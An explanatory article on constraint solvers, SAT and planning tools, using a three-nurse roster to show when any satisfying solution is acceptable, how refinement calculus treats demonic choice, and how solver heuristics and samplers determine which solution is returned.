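# Constraint solvers and declarative programming: when any satisfying solution is acceptable

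## What do solvers and declarative programs do?

In constraint programming, the user writes down the conditions a solution has to meet, but not how to find one. A program called a solver then searches for values that meet those conditions. *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail* (Freuder, 1997) set out the field's ideal, in which the user states the problem and the computer solves it. If the user specifies everything that matters about the answer and the machine supplies only the search, the result looks like the user's own optimization, much as a sum done on a calculator is still the user's sum. Solvers come closer to this ideal than almost any other software, so they are a good test case for whether a machine's search can belong to the person who asked for it.

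### A roster with eighteen answers

Three nurses, Ana, Ben and Cal, have to cover four nights. One nurse works each night, nobody works two nights in a row, and everybody works at least once.

A variable is a quantity whose value the solver has to find. The roster has four variables, one for each night, and each has the same domain (the set of values it may take): Ana, Ben or Cal. A constraint is a condition on those values, such as "the nurse on night 1 is not the nurse on night 2". The variables, domains and constraints together make up the specification, which is the set of formal conditions that a user gives to a solver. A satisfying solution is an output that meets every condition in the specification. Assigning the four nights in order to Ana, Ben, Ana and Cal is a satisfying solution, but assigning them to Ana, Ben, Ana and Ben is not, because Cal never works.

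With no constraints at all there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to fill the four nights. Forbidding consecutive nights leaves three options for the first night and two for each night after it, so 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24. Some of those 24 use only two nurses, who then have to alternate. There are three possible pairs, and either member of a pair can start, which makes six rosters to strike out. That leaves 18. In each of them one nurse works twice, so they are easy to list by initials:

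| Who works twice | On nights 1 and 3 | On nights 1 and 4 | On nights 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ABAC, ACAB | ABCA, ACBA | BACA, CABA |
| Ben | BABC, BCBA | BACB, BCAB | ABCB, CBAB |
| Cal | CACB, CBCA | CABC, CBAC | ACBC, BCAC |

A solver normally returns one of the eighteen. Which one depends on how it searches inside, and nothing in the specification settles the matter.

The textbook definition of a constraint satisfaction problem also includes no preference among solutions. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025), a set of test problems for language models that write constraint models, defines the problem by a set of variables, a finite domain for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint is a list of allowed combinations of values for some of the variables. For example, "Nights 1 and 2 differ" is a list of six allowed pairs. An assignment is feasible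 if every value comes from its variable's domain and every combination is on the relevant list, and the goal is "to find any feasible assignment". A user who prefers some feasible assignments to others has to express that preference in the constraints or in an objective.

### Five kinds of tool

Constraint solvers are one kind of declarative tool. Users of declarative tools state what must be true and leave the procedure to the machine. The tools differ mostly in the language users write these statements in.

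| Tool | What the user supplies | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | A formula of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Truth values that make the formula true, or the answer "unsatisfiable" | (x or y) and not x gives x false, y true |
| SMT solver | A formula that may also contain arithmetic, arrays or text strings | Values that make the formula true, or "unsatisfiable" | x + y = 10 and x > 2y, in whole numbers, gives x = 7, y = 3 |
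| Constraint solver | Variables, domains and constraints of almost any form | One value for each variable, or a report that none fit | Night 1 ≠ night 2, both from {Ana, Ben, Cal}, gives Ana, Ben |
| Logic programming system | Facts and rules, then a query | Values for which the query follows from the facts and rules | "Y can follow X if both are nurses and X is not Y"; asked who can follow Ana, it gives Ben |
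| Planner | An initial state, a set of actions and a goal | A sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal | Block A is on B, and the goal is B on A: unstack A, put A down, pick up B, stack B on A |

SAT is short for satisfiability, and SMT for satisfiability modulo theories. The theories are the rules of arithmetic, arrays and so on that the solver takes as given.

A user can often move a problem from one of these tools to another. To give the roster to a SAT solver, the user replaces the four variables with twelve true/false ones, such as "Ana works night 1". Four clauses then require somebody on each night, twelve forbid two nurses on the same night, nine forbid consecutive nights, and three require each nurse to work. Of the 4,096 ways to set these variables, only the same eighteen rosters satisfy all 28 clauses. If the ward adds a rule that nobody works more than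 once, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because three nurses cannot then cover four nights.

Tools differ in how naturally a user can state a problem in them. *Constraints and AI Planning* (Nareyek, Freuder et al., 2005) gives the example of two tasks that share a machine and must not overlap. In constraint programming, this takes a single ready-made constraint on the start times and durations. A SAT solver has only true/false variables, so the user has to break time into separate yes/no facts. This makes the encoding much larger and loses the information that time 3 comes before time 4.

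Kowalski (1979) expressed the division of labour in logic programming as "algorithm = logic + control". The logic is the program's knowledge about the problem, and the control is the machine's strategy for using that knowledge to reach an answer. A better strategy makes the program faster without changing the set of correct answers. Kowalski credited an earlier version of the idea to Pat Hayes, and noted that Edgar Codd had argued for a similar split in databases, with one component to define the logic of the data and another to store and retrieve it. This split lets a user ask a database for all customers in Cork without specifying which index to scan. In Freuder's ideal, the user writes the logic and the machine supplies all the control, but in practice people who write logic programs often order their rules with the search in mind.

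Planning looks different from the rest, because the answer is a series of steps and not a set of values. The difference is smaller than it looks. Nareyek and colleagues describe a method, which Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed, for turning a planning problem into a SAT problem. One fixes a number of steps n and writes the formula

I₀ ∧ TR₀ ∧ TR₁ ∧ … ∧ TRₙ₋₁ ∧ Gₙ

where ∧ means "and". I₀ describes the initial state at time 0, and Gₙ requires the goal to hold at time n. Each TRᵢ is true exactly when the world gets from time i to time i + 1 by a legal transition, so that, for instance, the arm puts down block B only if it is holding B. Any truth values that satisfy the whole formula spell out a plan of n steps. (For the two blocks in the table, n = 4 will do.) The method works well for short plans and badly for very long ones, because the formula grows with n.

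So a plan is a satisfying solution in the same sense as a roster. In planning, though, it matters more than elsewhere that the goal only partly describes the world at the end. A user who asks for B on A has specified where B goes but not where a third block, C, ends up.

### Any solution, or a best one

Everything so far concerns satisfaction, where the user wants any one solution. In optimization, the user also supplies an objective function, which scores each solution, and wants a solution with the highest or lowest score.

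In MiniZinc, a language for writing constraint models, the user must choose between asking for any solution and asking for the best one. A model contains either the line "solve satisfy" or a line that begins "solve maximize" or "solve minimize". According to the handbook, "solve satisfy" asks for values that satisfy the constraints, where "we do not care which one". Its example is colouring a map of Australia's seven regions with three colours so that neighbours differ. This problem has eighteen solutions, because the mainland can be coloured in six ways and Tasmania, which has no land border, can take any of the three colours in each case.

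In the handbook's second example, the user is baking cakes for a school fete. All the constraints are upper limits on ingredients, so baking nothing is one of the twelve combinations of banana and chocolate cakes they allow. If the user asks to maximize revenue, at $4.00 for a banana cake and $4.50 for a chocolate one, the solver returns two of each, worth $17.00. The next best combination, three banana cakes and one chocolate, brings in $16.50, so with this objective only one of the twelve combinations is acceptable.

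Objectives often fail to narrow the solutions to one. Suppose Cal comes from an agency and costs more than the others, so the ward asks for as few Cal nights as possible. Cal has to work at least once, so the best score is one night, and twelve of the eighteen rosters reach it. If the ward would also like Ben to take the first night, five of those twelve remain. A user can always force a single answer, for example by asking for the roster that comes first in alphabetical order (ABAC), but that choice wouldn't reflect anything the ward prefers.

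Google's *Employee Scheduling*, a tutorial for the company's OR-Tools solvers, starts with a larger case, in which four nurses cover three shifts a day for three days. Each nurse works at most one shift a day and at least two in all. With nine shifts to fill, one nurse must work three and the others two. Any of the four nurses can be the one who works three. That nurse works every day, on any of the three shifts, which gives 27 possibilities. The other nurses each miss a different day (6 ways), and the two who work each day can take the remaining shifts in either order (8 ways over the three days). Multiplying 4 × 27 × 6 × 8 gives 5,184 satisfying rosters.

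The tutorial then moves to five nurses over seven days, with 20 requests for particular shifts, and uses the solver to meet as many requests as possible. The solution meets 13, which is the maximum because the 20 requests fall on only 13 different shifts. Google describes this optimal schedule as "perhaps not the only one", and the printed output is enough to confirm that there are others. Nurses 0 and 1 both requested the third shift on the last day. Nurse 1 got it, and nurse 0 works the second shift instead. If they swap, the roster still obeys every rule and still meets 13 requests. The objective counts only the number of requests met, so it doesn't take into account which of the two nurses gets the shift or how evenly the met requests are spread. In the printed schedule, nurses 2 and 3 each get all four of their requests, while nurse 0 gets one of four.

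Formally, an objective works like one more constraint. If the best achievable score is f\*, an optimal solution is any solution that meets the constraints and scores f\*. Michailidis and colleagues mark answers this way because a problem may have several optima, so a correct answer may differ from the reference answer. It is simplest to count the objective as part of the specification, so that the satisfying solutions of an optimization problem are its optima, including ties.

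Optimization takes more work than satisfaction. For satisfaction, the solver can stop at the first solution it finds. For optimization, it also has to prove that nothing better exists, and MiniZinc prints a separate line of equals signs when it has such a proof. Many users never ask for optimization. Classical planning problems have no objective, as Nareyek and colleagues point out, although a planner may aim for fewer actions to guide its search. Of the 164 problems in DCP-Bench-Open, 54 have an objective, and any feasible solution is acceptable for the other 110. Most of the 164 come from research libraries, example collections and a university course, so that ratio is weak evidence about what industry uses solvers for.

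### Who writes the specification

Ten years later, Freuder (2007), in *Holy Grail Redux*, found progress towards this ideal disappointing. The original goals had been largely about making constraint programs easier to write and use, but most research had gone into faster algorithms. The first item on Freuder's list of what was missing was "a complete and correct representation of real problems". Freuder (2018), in *Progress towards the Holy Grail*, reported much progress, with many challenges left.

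Users seldom state the problem alone. Freuder (2024), in *Conversational Modeling for Constraint Satisfaction*, describes a conversation between a constraint programmer and someone who knows the ward or the factory, and argues that it is time to automate the programmer's role. Language models have since taken over much of that role. In the tests by Michailidis and colleagues, language models that turned plain-language descriptions into formal ones got up to 91% of the problems right. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, let a language model write a constraint model, run it, read the solver's output and revise the constraint model. The system solved all 101 problems in an earlier version of the same benchmark in each of three runs.

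Before that perfect score, Szeider had to repair the benchmark. Thirty-one problem statements were ambiguous. One problem was to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, but its statement didn't specify whether to round the distances or cut off the decimals, which can change the best route. Nineteen reference models also needed correction. Ten of these contained symmetry-breaking constraints, which modellers add so that the solver doesn't search through equivalent versions of the same solution. In the roster, such a constraint might require the nurses to make their first appearances in alphabetical order. Only ABAC, ABCA and ABCB satisfy it, so a grader that enforced it would reject fifteen of the eighteen correct rosters.

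In *joining forces on natural language formulations and evaluations*, a message to the field's mailing list, Tias Guns (2026) wrote that the biggest challenge in a five-year project had been collecting suitable problem descriptions and defining how to evaluate the models that a machine writes from them. Guns asked other laboratories for help, including with making the descriptions unambiguous. Better translation won't remove that difficulty, because if the user never gave the rounding rule, even a language model that translates perfectly has to get it from somewhere else.

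## When is every satisfying solution acceptable?

A user can take whatever a solver returns, without looking at it, only if none of the possible answers would be a mistake. Two sets make this exact. Let S be the set of satisfying solutions, and let A be the set of acceptable solutions, which are the outputs the user would endorse knowing all their relevant effects. The condition is

S ⊆ A

which means that every member of S is also a member of A. A specification that meets the condition is sufficient. A specification with even one satisfying solution outside A is incomplete.

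A program can check whether a roster belongs to S because the constraints define S, but nobody has written A down. Whether a roster belongs to A depends on what the user would think of it with full information, including facts the user has forgotten or never knew. A user can therefore sincerely believe that a specification is sufficient and be wrong, and checking the answer against the constraints won't reveal the mistake.

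The reverse condition, A ⊆ S, isn't needed. Suppose for now that the ward would accept any of its eighteen rosters. The symmetry-breaking rule about alphabetical order leaves only three of them, but the ward needs just one.

Excluding good solutions can still cause problems. If no roster meets the constraints, S is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the specification counts as sufficient even though the solver can only return "unsatisfiable". A useful specification also needs at least one satisfying solution.

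In a pure satisfaction problem, adding constraints to a sufficient specification can never make it incomplete, because S only shrinks. Adding constraints can make a specification incomplete when there is an objective. Suppose the ward that asks for as few Cal nights as possible can accept at most one. All twelve optimal rosters are within that limit. If a new constraint requires Cal to work nights 1 and 3, the optimal rosters become CACB and CBCA, which both exceed the limit.

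### Angels and demons

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to prove programs correct. A specification often permits several results, and someone relying on the program doesn't know which one it will produce. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997), a textbook on deriving programs from specifications, treats both programs and specifications as contracts between agents, which can be people, computers or components of a larger system. A contract states which actions are permitted and which agent makes each choice.

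Back and von Wright then take one agent's side, calling that agent the angel and the other the demon. The angel has no influence over the demon's choices, so anyone who wants to be certain of a result has to be "prepared for the worst", even though the demon need not be hostile. *Reasoning About Interactive Systems* (Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright, 1999) applies this to ordinary software, with the user as the angel and the computer as the demon.

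A computer can be said to make choices even when its behaviour is completely determined. As Back and von Wright explain, that behaviour can still look arbitrary to the user, who can't see the internal details that determine it. Designers hide those details deliberately so that they can change them later. The user therefore has a practical reason to assume the worst, because knowing which roster the current version of a solver returns gives no assurance about what the next version will return.

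The test for success depends on who makes the choice. If the angel chooses, it is enough that one permitted outcome is good, because the angel will take that one. If the demon chooses, every permitted outcome has to be good. With S for the permitted outcomes and A for the good ones:

- angelic choice succeeds when S ∩ A ≠ ∅ (the two sets share at least one member)
- demonic choice succeeds when S ⊆ A

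So a specification is sufficient under the same condition that the refinement calculus sets for demonic choice. If that condition holds, any solver that returns satisfying solutions will give the user an acceptable answer, however it works internally.

The calculus is named after refinement, a relation between contracts. One contract refines another if it lets the angel achieve everything the other did. Removing some of the demon's options is therefore a refinement. In one of Back and von Wright's examples, a contract lets the demon set x to any whole number from 0 to 9. A program that always sets x to 3 implements it correctly, and so does one that sets x to either 3 or 7. Similarly, a program that only prints ABAC is a correct implementation of the roster specification. An implementer may discard permitted outcomes but may not add any, which also shows why the user doesn't need A ⊆ S.

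### The square-root contract

Back and von Wright give a contract for computing a square root in which both parties make a choice:

{x, e := x₀, e₀ | x₀ ≥ 0 ∧ e₀ > 0}

[x := x₁ | −e ≤ x − x₁² ≤ e]

Curly brackets mark a choice by the angel, and square brackets mark a choice by the demon. In the first line, the user supplies a number x₀ and a precision e₀. The precision must be greater than zero, and the number must not be negative, since no real number has a square close to −4, for example. In the second line, the computer replaces x with some x₁ whose square differs from x by at most e.

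If x₀ = 9 and e₀ = 0.01, the computer may return any number whose square lies between 8.99 and 9.01. These are the numbers from about 2.9983 to 3.0017 and from about −3.0017 to −2.9983.

Suppose the user of this contract needs a result within 0.001 of a true root. If the user chooses a precision of 0.01, the computer may return 3.0015, which is too far from 3. With a precision of 0.005, every permitted result is close enough. Choosing 0.005 is therefore what Back and von Wright call a winning strategy, a way to reach the goal whatever the demon (here, the computer) does.

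Now suppose the user wants the side of a square field with an area of 9, so only the positive root makes sense. However small e is, −3 still meets the contract. Back and von Wright comment that the contract determines the result only up to the given precision. If x can be negative, their comment is true of its size but not its sign. Adding x₁ ≥ 0 to the second line of the contract rules out the negative root. This change is a refinement because it takes options away from the demon.

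The contract also allows large relative errors in the roots of small numbers, because e limits only the error in the square. For x₀ = 0.0001 and e₀ = 0.01, the computer may return 0.1, which is ten times the true root of 0.01. Here the user can fix the problem by choosing a smaller e₀, without changing the contract.

The roles swap for whoever writes the square-root routine. The user is now the demon, so the routine has to work for every non-negative number and every positive precision. *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts* (Back, 2010) points out that a contract also settles who is to blame if things go wrong.

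### Ana's Thursdays

Suppose the four nights on the roster run from Monday to Thursday, and Ana cannot work Thursdays. Everybody on the ward knows this, so nobody thought to add it to the specification. Six of the eighteen rosters put Ana on Thursday: ABCA, ACBA, BACA, CABA, BCBA and CBCA. S still has eighteen members, but A has only twelve, so the specification is incomplete.

How much harm this does depends on the solver. A helpful solver would somehow return an acceptable roster whenever one existed. A solver that picked uniformly at random would put Ana on Thursday one time in three, and a worst-case solver would do so every time.

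Real solvers mostly follow a search order, and that order incidentally determines which solution they return. A simple solver that fills the nights in turn and tries the names alphabetically will find ABAC first, which happens to be acceptable. If it tries the names in reverse, it will find CBCA first, and Ana will have to work on Thursday. Both solutions satisfy the stated constraints, so a ward that got ABAC would have no sign that a constraint was missing.

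Some programmers do rely on the solver to find values that make their program work. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (Barman, Bodík and colleagues, 2010) extends a programming language with an operator called "choose", which stands in for code the programmer hasn't worked out yet. The system searches for values that let the program finish without violating any of the programmer's assertions (conditions that must hold at a given point). Under angelic choice, the program counts as correct if such values exist for every input.

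In one case study by Barman and colleagues, a programmer has to sort red, white and blue pebbles by swapping them, and starts with a program that may swap any two pebbles any number of times. Thousands of runs sort the pebbles, but the swaps look arbitrary, and the programmer was hoping for a pattern that would work as a general method. The researchers warn that most successful runs may "abuse" the operator's foresight, solving each input in a way that matches no simple algorithm. The remedy is to add assertions that exclude such runs.

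The choose operator, like a constraint solver, is angelic only with respect to the conditions that the programmer has stated. A good solver will find a satisfying roster even if only one candidate in a billion satisfies the constraints, but it has no information that favours the twelve acceptable rosters over the six others. The user can rely on it to meet the constraints, but should treat its choice among the satisfying rosters as demonic, meaning that it could return the worst of them.

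### Measuring the remaining choice

The remaining choice is the freedom that the specification leaves to the solver, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of satisfying solutions. One bit is a choice between two solutions, and each further bit doubles the number of solutions. With no constraints, the roster has 81 possibilities, or 6.34 bits. The stated constraints cut these to 18, or 4.17 bits, so they remove 2.17 bits. The Thursday rule reduces the 18 to 12, or 3.58 bits.

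| Specification | Satisfying rosters | Remaining choice | Rosters with Ana on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 81 | 6.34 bits | 27 |
| The stated constraints | 18 | 4.17 bits | 6 |
| Stated constraints, names first appear in alphabetical order | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 |
| Stated constraints, Ana not on Thursday | 12 | 3.58 bits | 0 |

The stated constraints rule out most of the 81 possible rosters, but the share with Ana on Thursday stays at a third. The alphabetical rule leaves only three rosters, but one of them is ABCA, which has Ana on Thursday, so the share is still a third. The Thursday rule makes the specification sufficient, and it leaves the solver four times as many rosters as the alphabetical rule does, a difference of two bits.

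A count of bits therefore measures how much the user has left open, but not whether any of it matters. In the square root example, if the computer prints six decimal places, then for x₀ = 9 and e₀ = 0.01 there are 3,334 permitted positive results and as many negative ones, which leaves 12.7 bits of choice. Of these, 11.7 are harmless because they concern digits that the user chose not to care about when setting the precision. The remaining bit is the sign, and it makes half of the permitted results useless to the owner of the field.

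The measure also depends on how finely you describe the solutions. Printing a seventh decimal would add about 3.3 bits to the remaining choice without making anyone worse off. It's probably best to treat the number as a rough indication of how much a user has to think about, and to focus on finding out which differences between solutions the user cares about.

### Picking, choosing and not knowing

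Leftover freedom is harmless when the user is indifferent to how the solver resolves it. The standard account of indifference comes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, in which people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical.

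Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of someone who offers you one candy from a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. If you would like one, you have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial, since it is defined by the symmetry of the preferences, not the size of the stakes. It matters a great deal to a hospital ward that some nurse comes every night, but the ward can still let a solver pick from the twelve remaining rosters if it is truly indifferent among them.

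People can feel indifferent between options because they don't know how the options differ. If one of the candies contained nuts and you were allergic to them, you would still reach into the bowl without a preference as long as you thought the candies were identical. Similarly, the ward manager who forgot about Ana's Thursdays might well say that any of the eighteen rosters would do. This is why the definition of an acceptable solution refers to what the user would endorse knowing all the relevant effects. Forgetting a fact changes what the manager believes about A, but the six bad rosters are still outside it.

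A user can also know everything relevant and have no preference, yet still not be indifferent. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) describes a test for this. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream definitely makes the pie better. If the two desserts had been equally good, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet. If you still find neither better, the original desserts weren't equally good.

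A ward manager could run the same test on two rosters, one with more familiar faces for the patients and one with more rest for the staff. If adding a slightly longer handover between shifts to either roster would make the manager prefer it, the manager was indifferent between the two. If it wouldn't, the manager's lack of preference has some other explanation.

Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better and they aren't equal. Some hold that the options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang argues that in typical hard choices, such as those between careers, the options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. The distinction affects what a rational person may do. In Chang's scheme, a person can rationally pick between equal options, for instance by tossing a coin, but can only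 "plump" for one of two incomparable options, which means selecting it arbitrarily, without guidance from reason.

An objective function cannot represent two solutions as incomparable, because it gives each a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose a manager scores two rosters at 10, and a longer handover raises one of them to 10.1. The solver will return the improved roster every time, although the manager still has no preference between them. Equal scores may mean that the user is indifferent, or only that the user had to enter some number.

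It is less clear whether a user may leave a hard choice to a solver. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) holds that hard cases are marked partly by its seeming wrong to pick an option arbitrarily. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* defends the more permissive view that picking is legitimate in hard choices, though plumping is impermissible. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as four ways to decide when reasons don't settle the choice, and allows that each may be appropriate in different circumstances.

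Even when every satisfying solution is acceptable (S ⊆ A), a person can have a fair complaint about how one was chosen. For example, someone might be willing to endorse either of two careers and still object to a solver's search order deciding between them.

### What the condition takes for granted

The condition doesn't cover that complaint because S and A contain only outputs. For a map colouring, the output is usually all that matters. In other cases, people also care how the solver reached its answer, or what an outsider could infer about secret data from that answer.

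The condition also depends on the model matching the world. Back and von Wright begin by assuming that a state describes the world, and their contracts can refer only to attributes of that state. In their calculus, an assignment by definition changes only the attribute it names, but a robot arm that stacks blocks may also scratch the table. If the state has no attribute for scratches, no proof about the plan will cover them. The facts in a model can also be out of date. If Cal has left the agency since the manager typed in the names, all eighteen rosters fail, because Cal works in every one.

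Finally, the condition applies to a task the user does once. A ward might accept ABAC in any single week but object to it as the roster for every week of the year, since Ana would then work half of all the nights. The user can fix this by treating the whole year as one output and adding constraints that link the weeks. Without those constraints, each week the solver can pick any of the twelve rosters that respect Ana's Thursdays, so the remaining choice grows from 3.58 bits for one week to about 186 bits for fifty-two.

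## How does a solver pick one solution out of many?

In most solvers, rules that programmers added to speed up the search determine those 186 bits. These rules are easiest to understand in SAT solvers, where each variable has only two possible values.

### Decide, propagate, learn, jump back

Most SAT solvers for practical problems work by conflict-driven clause learning. A clause is a set of alternatives, such as "Ana works night 1, or Ben does, or Cal does", and a solution has to make every clause true. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Better Decision Heuristics in CDCL through Local Search and Target Phases*, set out the standard procedure, which repeats four steps:

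1. Decide: pick a variable that has no value yet and make it true or false.
2. Propagate: if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, make the last one true. Repeat until nothing more follows.
3. Learn: if propagation makes every alternative in some clause false, trace this conflict to the assignments that caused it, and add a clause that forbids the combination.
4. Jump back: undo decisions until the new clause can take effect, then carry on.

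The search ends when every variable has a value. It also ends if a conflict occurs with no decisions left to undo, in which case the formula is unsatisfiable.

The formula "exactly one of x and y is true" has two clauses, "x or y" and "not x or not y", and two solutions. A solver without modern refinements assigns x first. If its default value is true, the second clause then forces y to be false. If its default is false, the first clause forces y to be true. Neither choice causes a conflict, so the solver returns the first solution it reaches, which depends on the default value.

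Real solvers have different defaults. Cai and colleagues mention that MiniSAT, an influential solver, always tried false in its 2005 competition version. *A Dynamic Phase Selection Strategy for Satisfiability Solvers* (2012) remarks that no evidence shows this policy to be always efficient. The newer solver CaDiCaL starts with true, according to its manual page, Debian's *CADICAL(1)*. (CaDiCaL also tries some shortcuts, so its answer to a formula this small may come from one of those.)

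The default matters just as much for the roster. Suppose a plain solver takes the twelve variables night by night, in the order Ana, Ben, Cal. With true as the default, it decides that Ana works night 1, which rules out Ben and Cal on that night and Ana on night 2. It then decides that Ben works night 2 and Ana works night 3. Cal hasn't worked yet, so propagation puts Cal on night 4, and the roster is ABAC.

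With false as the default, the solver decides that Ana doesn't work night 1 and that Ben doesn't either, so Cal has to. It then decides that Ana doesn't work night 2, which leaves only Ben, and that she doesn't work night 3, which leaves only Cal. Ana now has to work night 4, so the roster is CBCA. Changing this one setting has given Ana the Thursday shift that the ward forgot to rule out.

Neither run needs the last two steps. The solver needs them if the ward adds that Ana and Cal may each work only one night and that Ben is away on night 2. With true as the default, the solver again starts by putting Ana on night 1. Ana can't work again and Ben is away, so Cal gets night 2 and can't work again either. That leaves only Ben for nights 3 and 4, which breaks the rule against consecutive nights.

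The whole chain follows from the decision about night 1, so the solver learns the clause "Ana does not work night 1". It undoes that decision, and would also undo any unrelated earlier decisions, because the new clause holds regardless of them. The solver then decides that Ben works night 1, Ana night 2 and Ben night 3, and ends with BABC.

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) describes learned clauses as a cache of the causes of failure, which should save the solver from repeating work. A learned clause follows from the original ones, so it never removes a solution, but it changes where the solver searches next.

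Modern solvers choose the order of variables as they search. Many keep an activity score for each variable, raise it when the variable is involved in a conflict, and next assign the unassigned variable with the highest score. Most also use phase saving, which gives a variable the last value it had, or a default if it hasn't had one. Some periodically reset the saved values so that the search doesn't stay in one region. The solution therefore depends on the history of conflicts, which can depend on the order in which the user wrote the variables and constraints.

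Cai and colleagues consider the choice of truth value the most important heuristic for satisfiable formulas, because a solver that always guessed right could assign the variables in any order. They add that this choice "does not influence correctness nor termination". Developers can therefore tune it for speed.

### The same freedom in other tools

SMT solvers often have a SAT solver at their core, so they inherit this kind of default. Libre-Chip's copy of the parameter file for Z3, a widely used SMT solver, lists random and saved truth values among the options. An SMT solver also has to find numbers. The earlier example, x + y = 10 and x > 2y in whole numbers, has infinitely many solutions because y can be 3 or any lower whole number. A user who wanted positive numbers but didn't say so might get x = 11 and y = −1.

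Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries facts and rules from top to bottom, so the order of the lines in the program determines which solution it finds first. When a user asks who can follow Ana, Prolog returns Ben first if the line "Ben is a nurse" comes before "Cal is a nurse", and Cal first if the order is reversed. The user can request more answers, but a program that takes only the first will always get the same nurse.

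Constraint solvers alternate between assigning a value to a variable and removing values that no longer fit, much as SAT solvers do. The search strategy specifies which variable to take next and which of its values to try first. MiniZinc lets the user write the strategy into the model, for example to try the names alphabetically, which gave ABAC earlier, or in reverse.

A planner usually follows a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, and several states often have the same estimate. In the earlier example, block A sat on B and the goal was B on A. If a third block, C, stands on the table, the planner can put A on the table or on top of C. Both plans reach the goal in four steps, so even asking for the shortest plan doesn't determine whether C ends up at the bottom of a tower.

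Integer programming solvers, which find the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints, can strongly favour one solution. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. Three of the four ways to fill the places include the twins, and the fourth is to admit the other three applicants. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always returned the fourth, whatever order the researchers entered the variables in, so the twins were never admitted, "for no clear reason".

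Changing the random seed may not produce a different solution. When Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021) tried it for matching kidney donors with patients in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, the solver kept returning the same solutions. Shuffling the problem can work better. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) randomly ordered the variables and constraints before each run, which spread the transplants over many more patients. Reordering doesn't always change the answer, as the example of the twins shows, so a user has to test it on the problem at hand.

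### Taking control of the pick

Some solvers have a setting for picking truth values at random, as a manual page hosted by Arch Linux shows, but this doesn't make all solutions equally likely. The formula "x or y" has three solutions. Suppose the solver picks a random value for x first. Half the time x is false, so y has to be true. When x is true, the solver picks y at random as well, so the other two solutions each come up a quarter of the time.

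*Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) describes UniGen, a sampling program that gets much closer to giving each solution an equal chance. UniGen adds random parity conditions, each requiring an even (or odd) number of the variables on a random list to be true. Each condition splits the set of solutions roughly in half, so several together divide it into small cells of roughly equal size. The program chooses a cell at random, finds the solutions in it and picks one at random.

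The roster is small enough to show every cell. The first condition below counts how many of these three statements are true: Ana works night 1, Ben works night 2, and Ana works night 4. The second does the same for two statements: Ana works night 2, and Ben works night 4.

| First count | Second count | Rosters in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Odd | ACAB, BACA, CABA, CBAB |
| Odd | Even | ABCA, ACBC, BCBA, CBAC |
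| Even | Odd | ABCB, BABC, BCAB, CABC |
| Even | Even | ABAC, ACBA, BACB, BCAC, CACB, CBCA |

If the ward always used these two conditions, each roster in the last cell would have a 1 in 24 chance of being picked, and every other roster would have a 1 in 16 chance. If all the rosters were equally likely, each would have a 1 in 18 chance. Drawing new conditions for each sample evens out the chances. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes UniGen as the first algorithm to guarantee nearly uniform sampling on problems with hundreds of thousands of variables.

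Each sample takes extra work because the solver has to find all the solutions in a cell, and long parity conditions slow it down. UniGen can shorten the conditions by using only variables that determine all the rest. In the roster, eight of the twelve variables are enough, because Cal works whenever neither Ana nor Ben does.

A user may want several solutions that differ from each other rather than one random solution, for instance to find out which differences matter. The basic method is to solve the problem, add a constraint that excludes the solution found, and solve again. This doesn't guarantee variety, since after ABAC the solver may return CBAC, which differs on only one night. If the user requires all four nights to differ, the solver has to return something like BACB. Each further solution takes another search, and the list of exclusions grows.

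The opposite aim is to get the same solution every time, whichever solver or computer does the work. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, give two reasons to want this. People may need to agree on a number for cryptography without trusting each other's random choices. A project that runs calculations on volunteers' computers can also check results by giving the same task to several computers, but this only works if all computers that do the task correctly return the same answer.

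Gat and Goldwasser define a type of algorithm that uses randomness to search quickly but, with high probability, returns the same correct solution on every run. One of their methods builds the alphabetically first solution piece by piece, using yes/no questions. For the roster, it would first check whether any satisfying roster starts with A, and one does. None starts with AA, but at least one starts with AB, and at least one with ABA. Neither ABAA nor ABAB satisfies the constraints, so the method returns ABAC.

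They also prove when such an algorithm exists. A search problem has one exactly when a deterministic procedure can solve it in polynomial time with the help of yes/no questions that a randomized algorithm can answer quickly and reliably. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.)

For a SAT problem, the natural yes/no question is whether a given set of starting values extends to a solution. In general that is as hard as SAT itself, and no fast randomized method is known, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast way to find canonical solutions. In practice, if the solver handles the formula well, a user can find the alphabetically first solution with at most one extra search per variable. The plain solver reached ABAC without extra searches because it took the variables in a fixed order and always tried true first. Making a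 modern solver follow the same rule disables the activity scores and saved values that make it fast.

### The extra night, every week

A ward that always takes the alphabetically first roster gets ABAC (Ana, Ben, Ana, Cal) every week. Over a year, Ana works 52 more nights than either Ben or Cal, and the ward might object to that.

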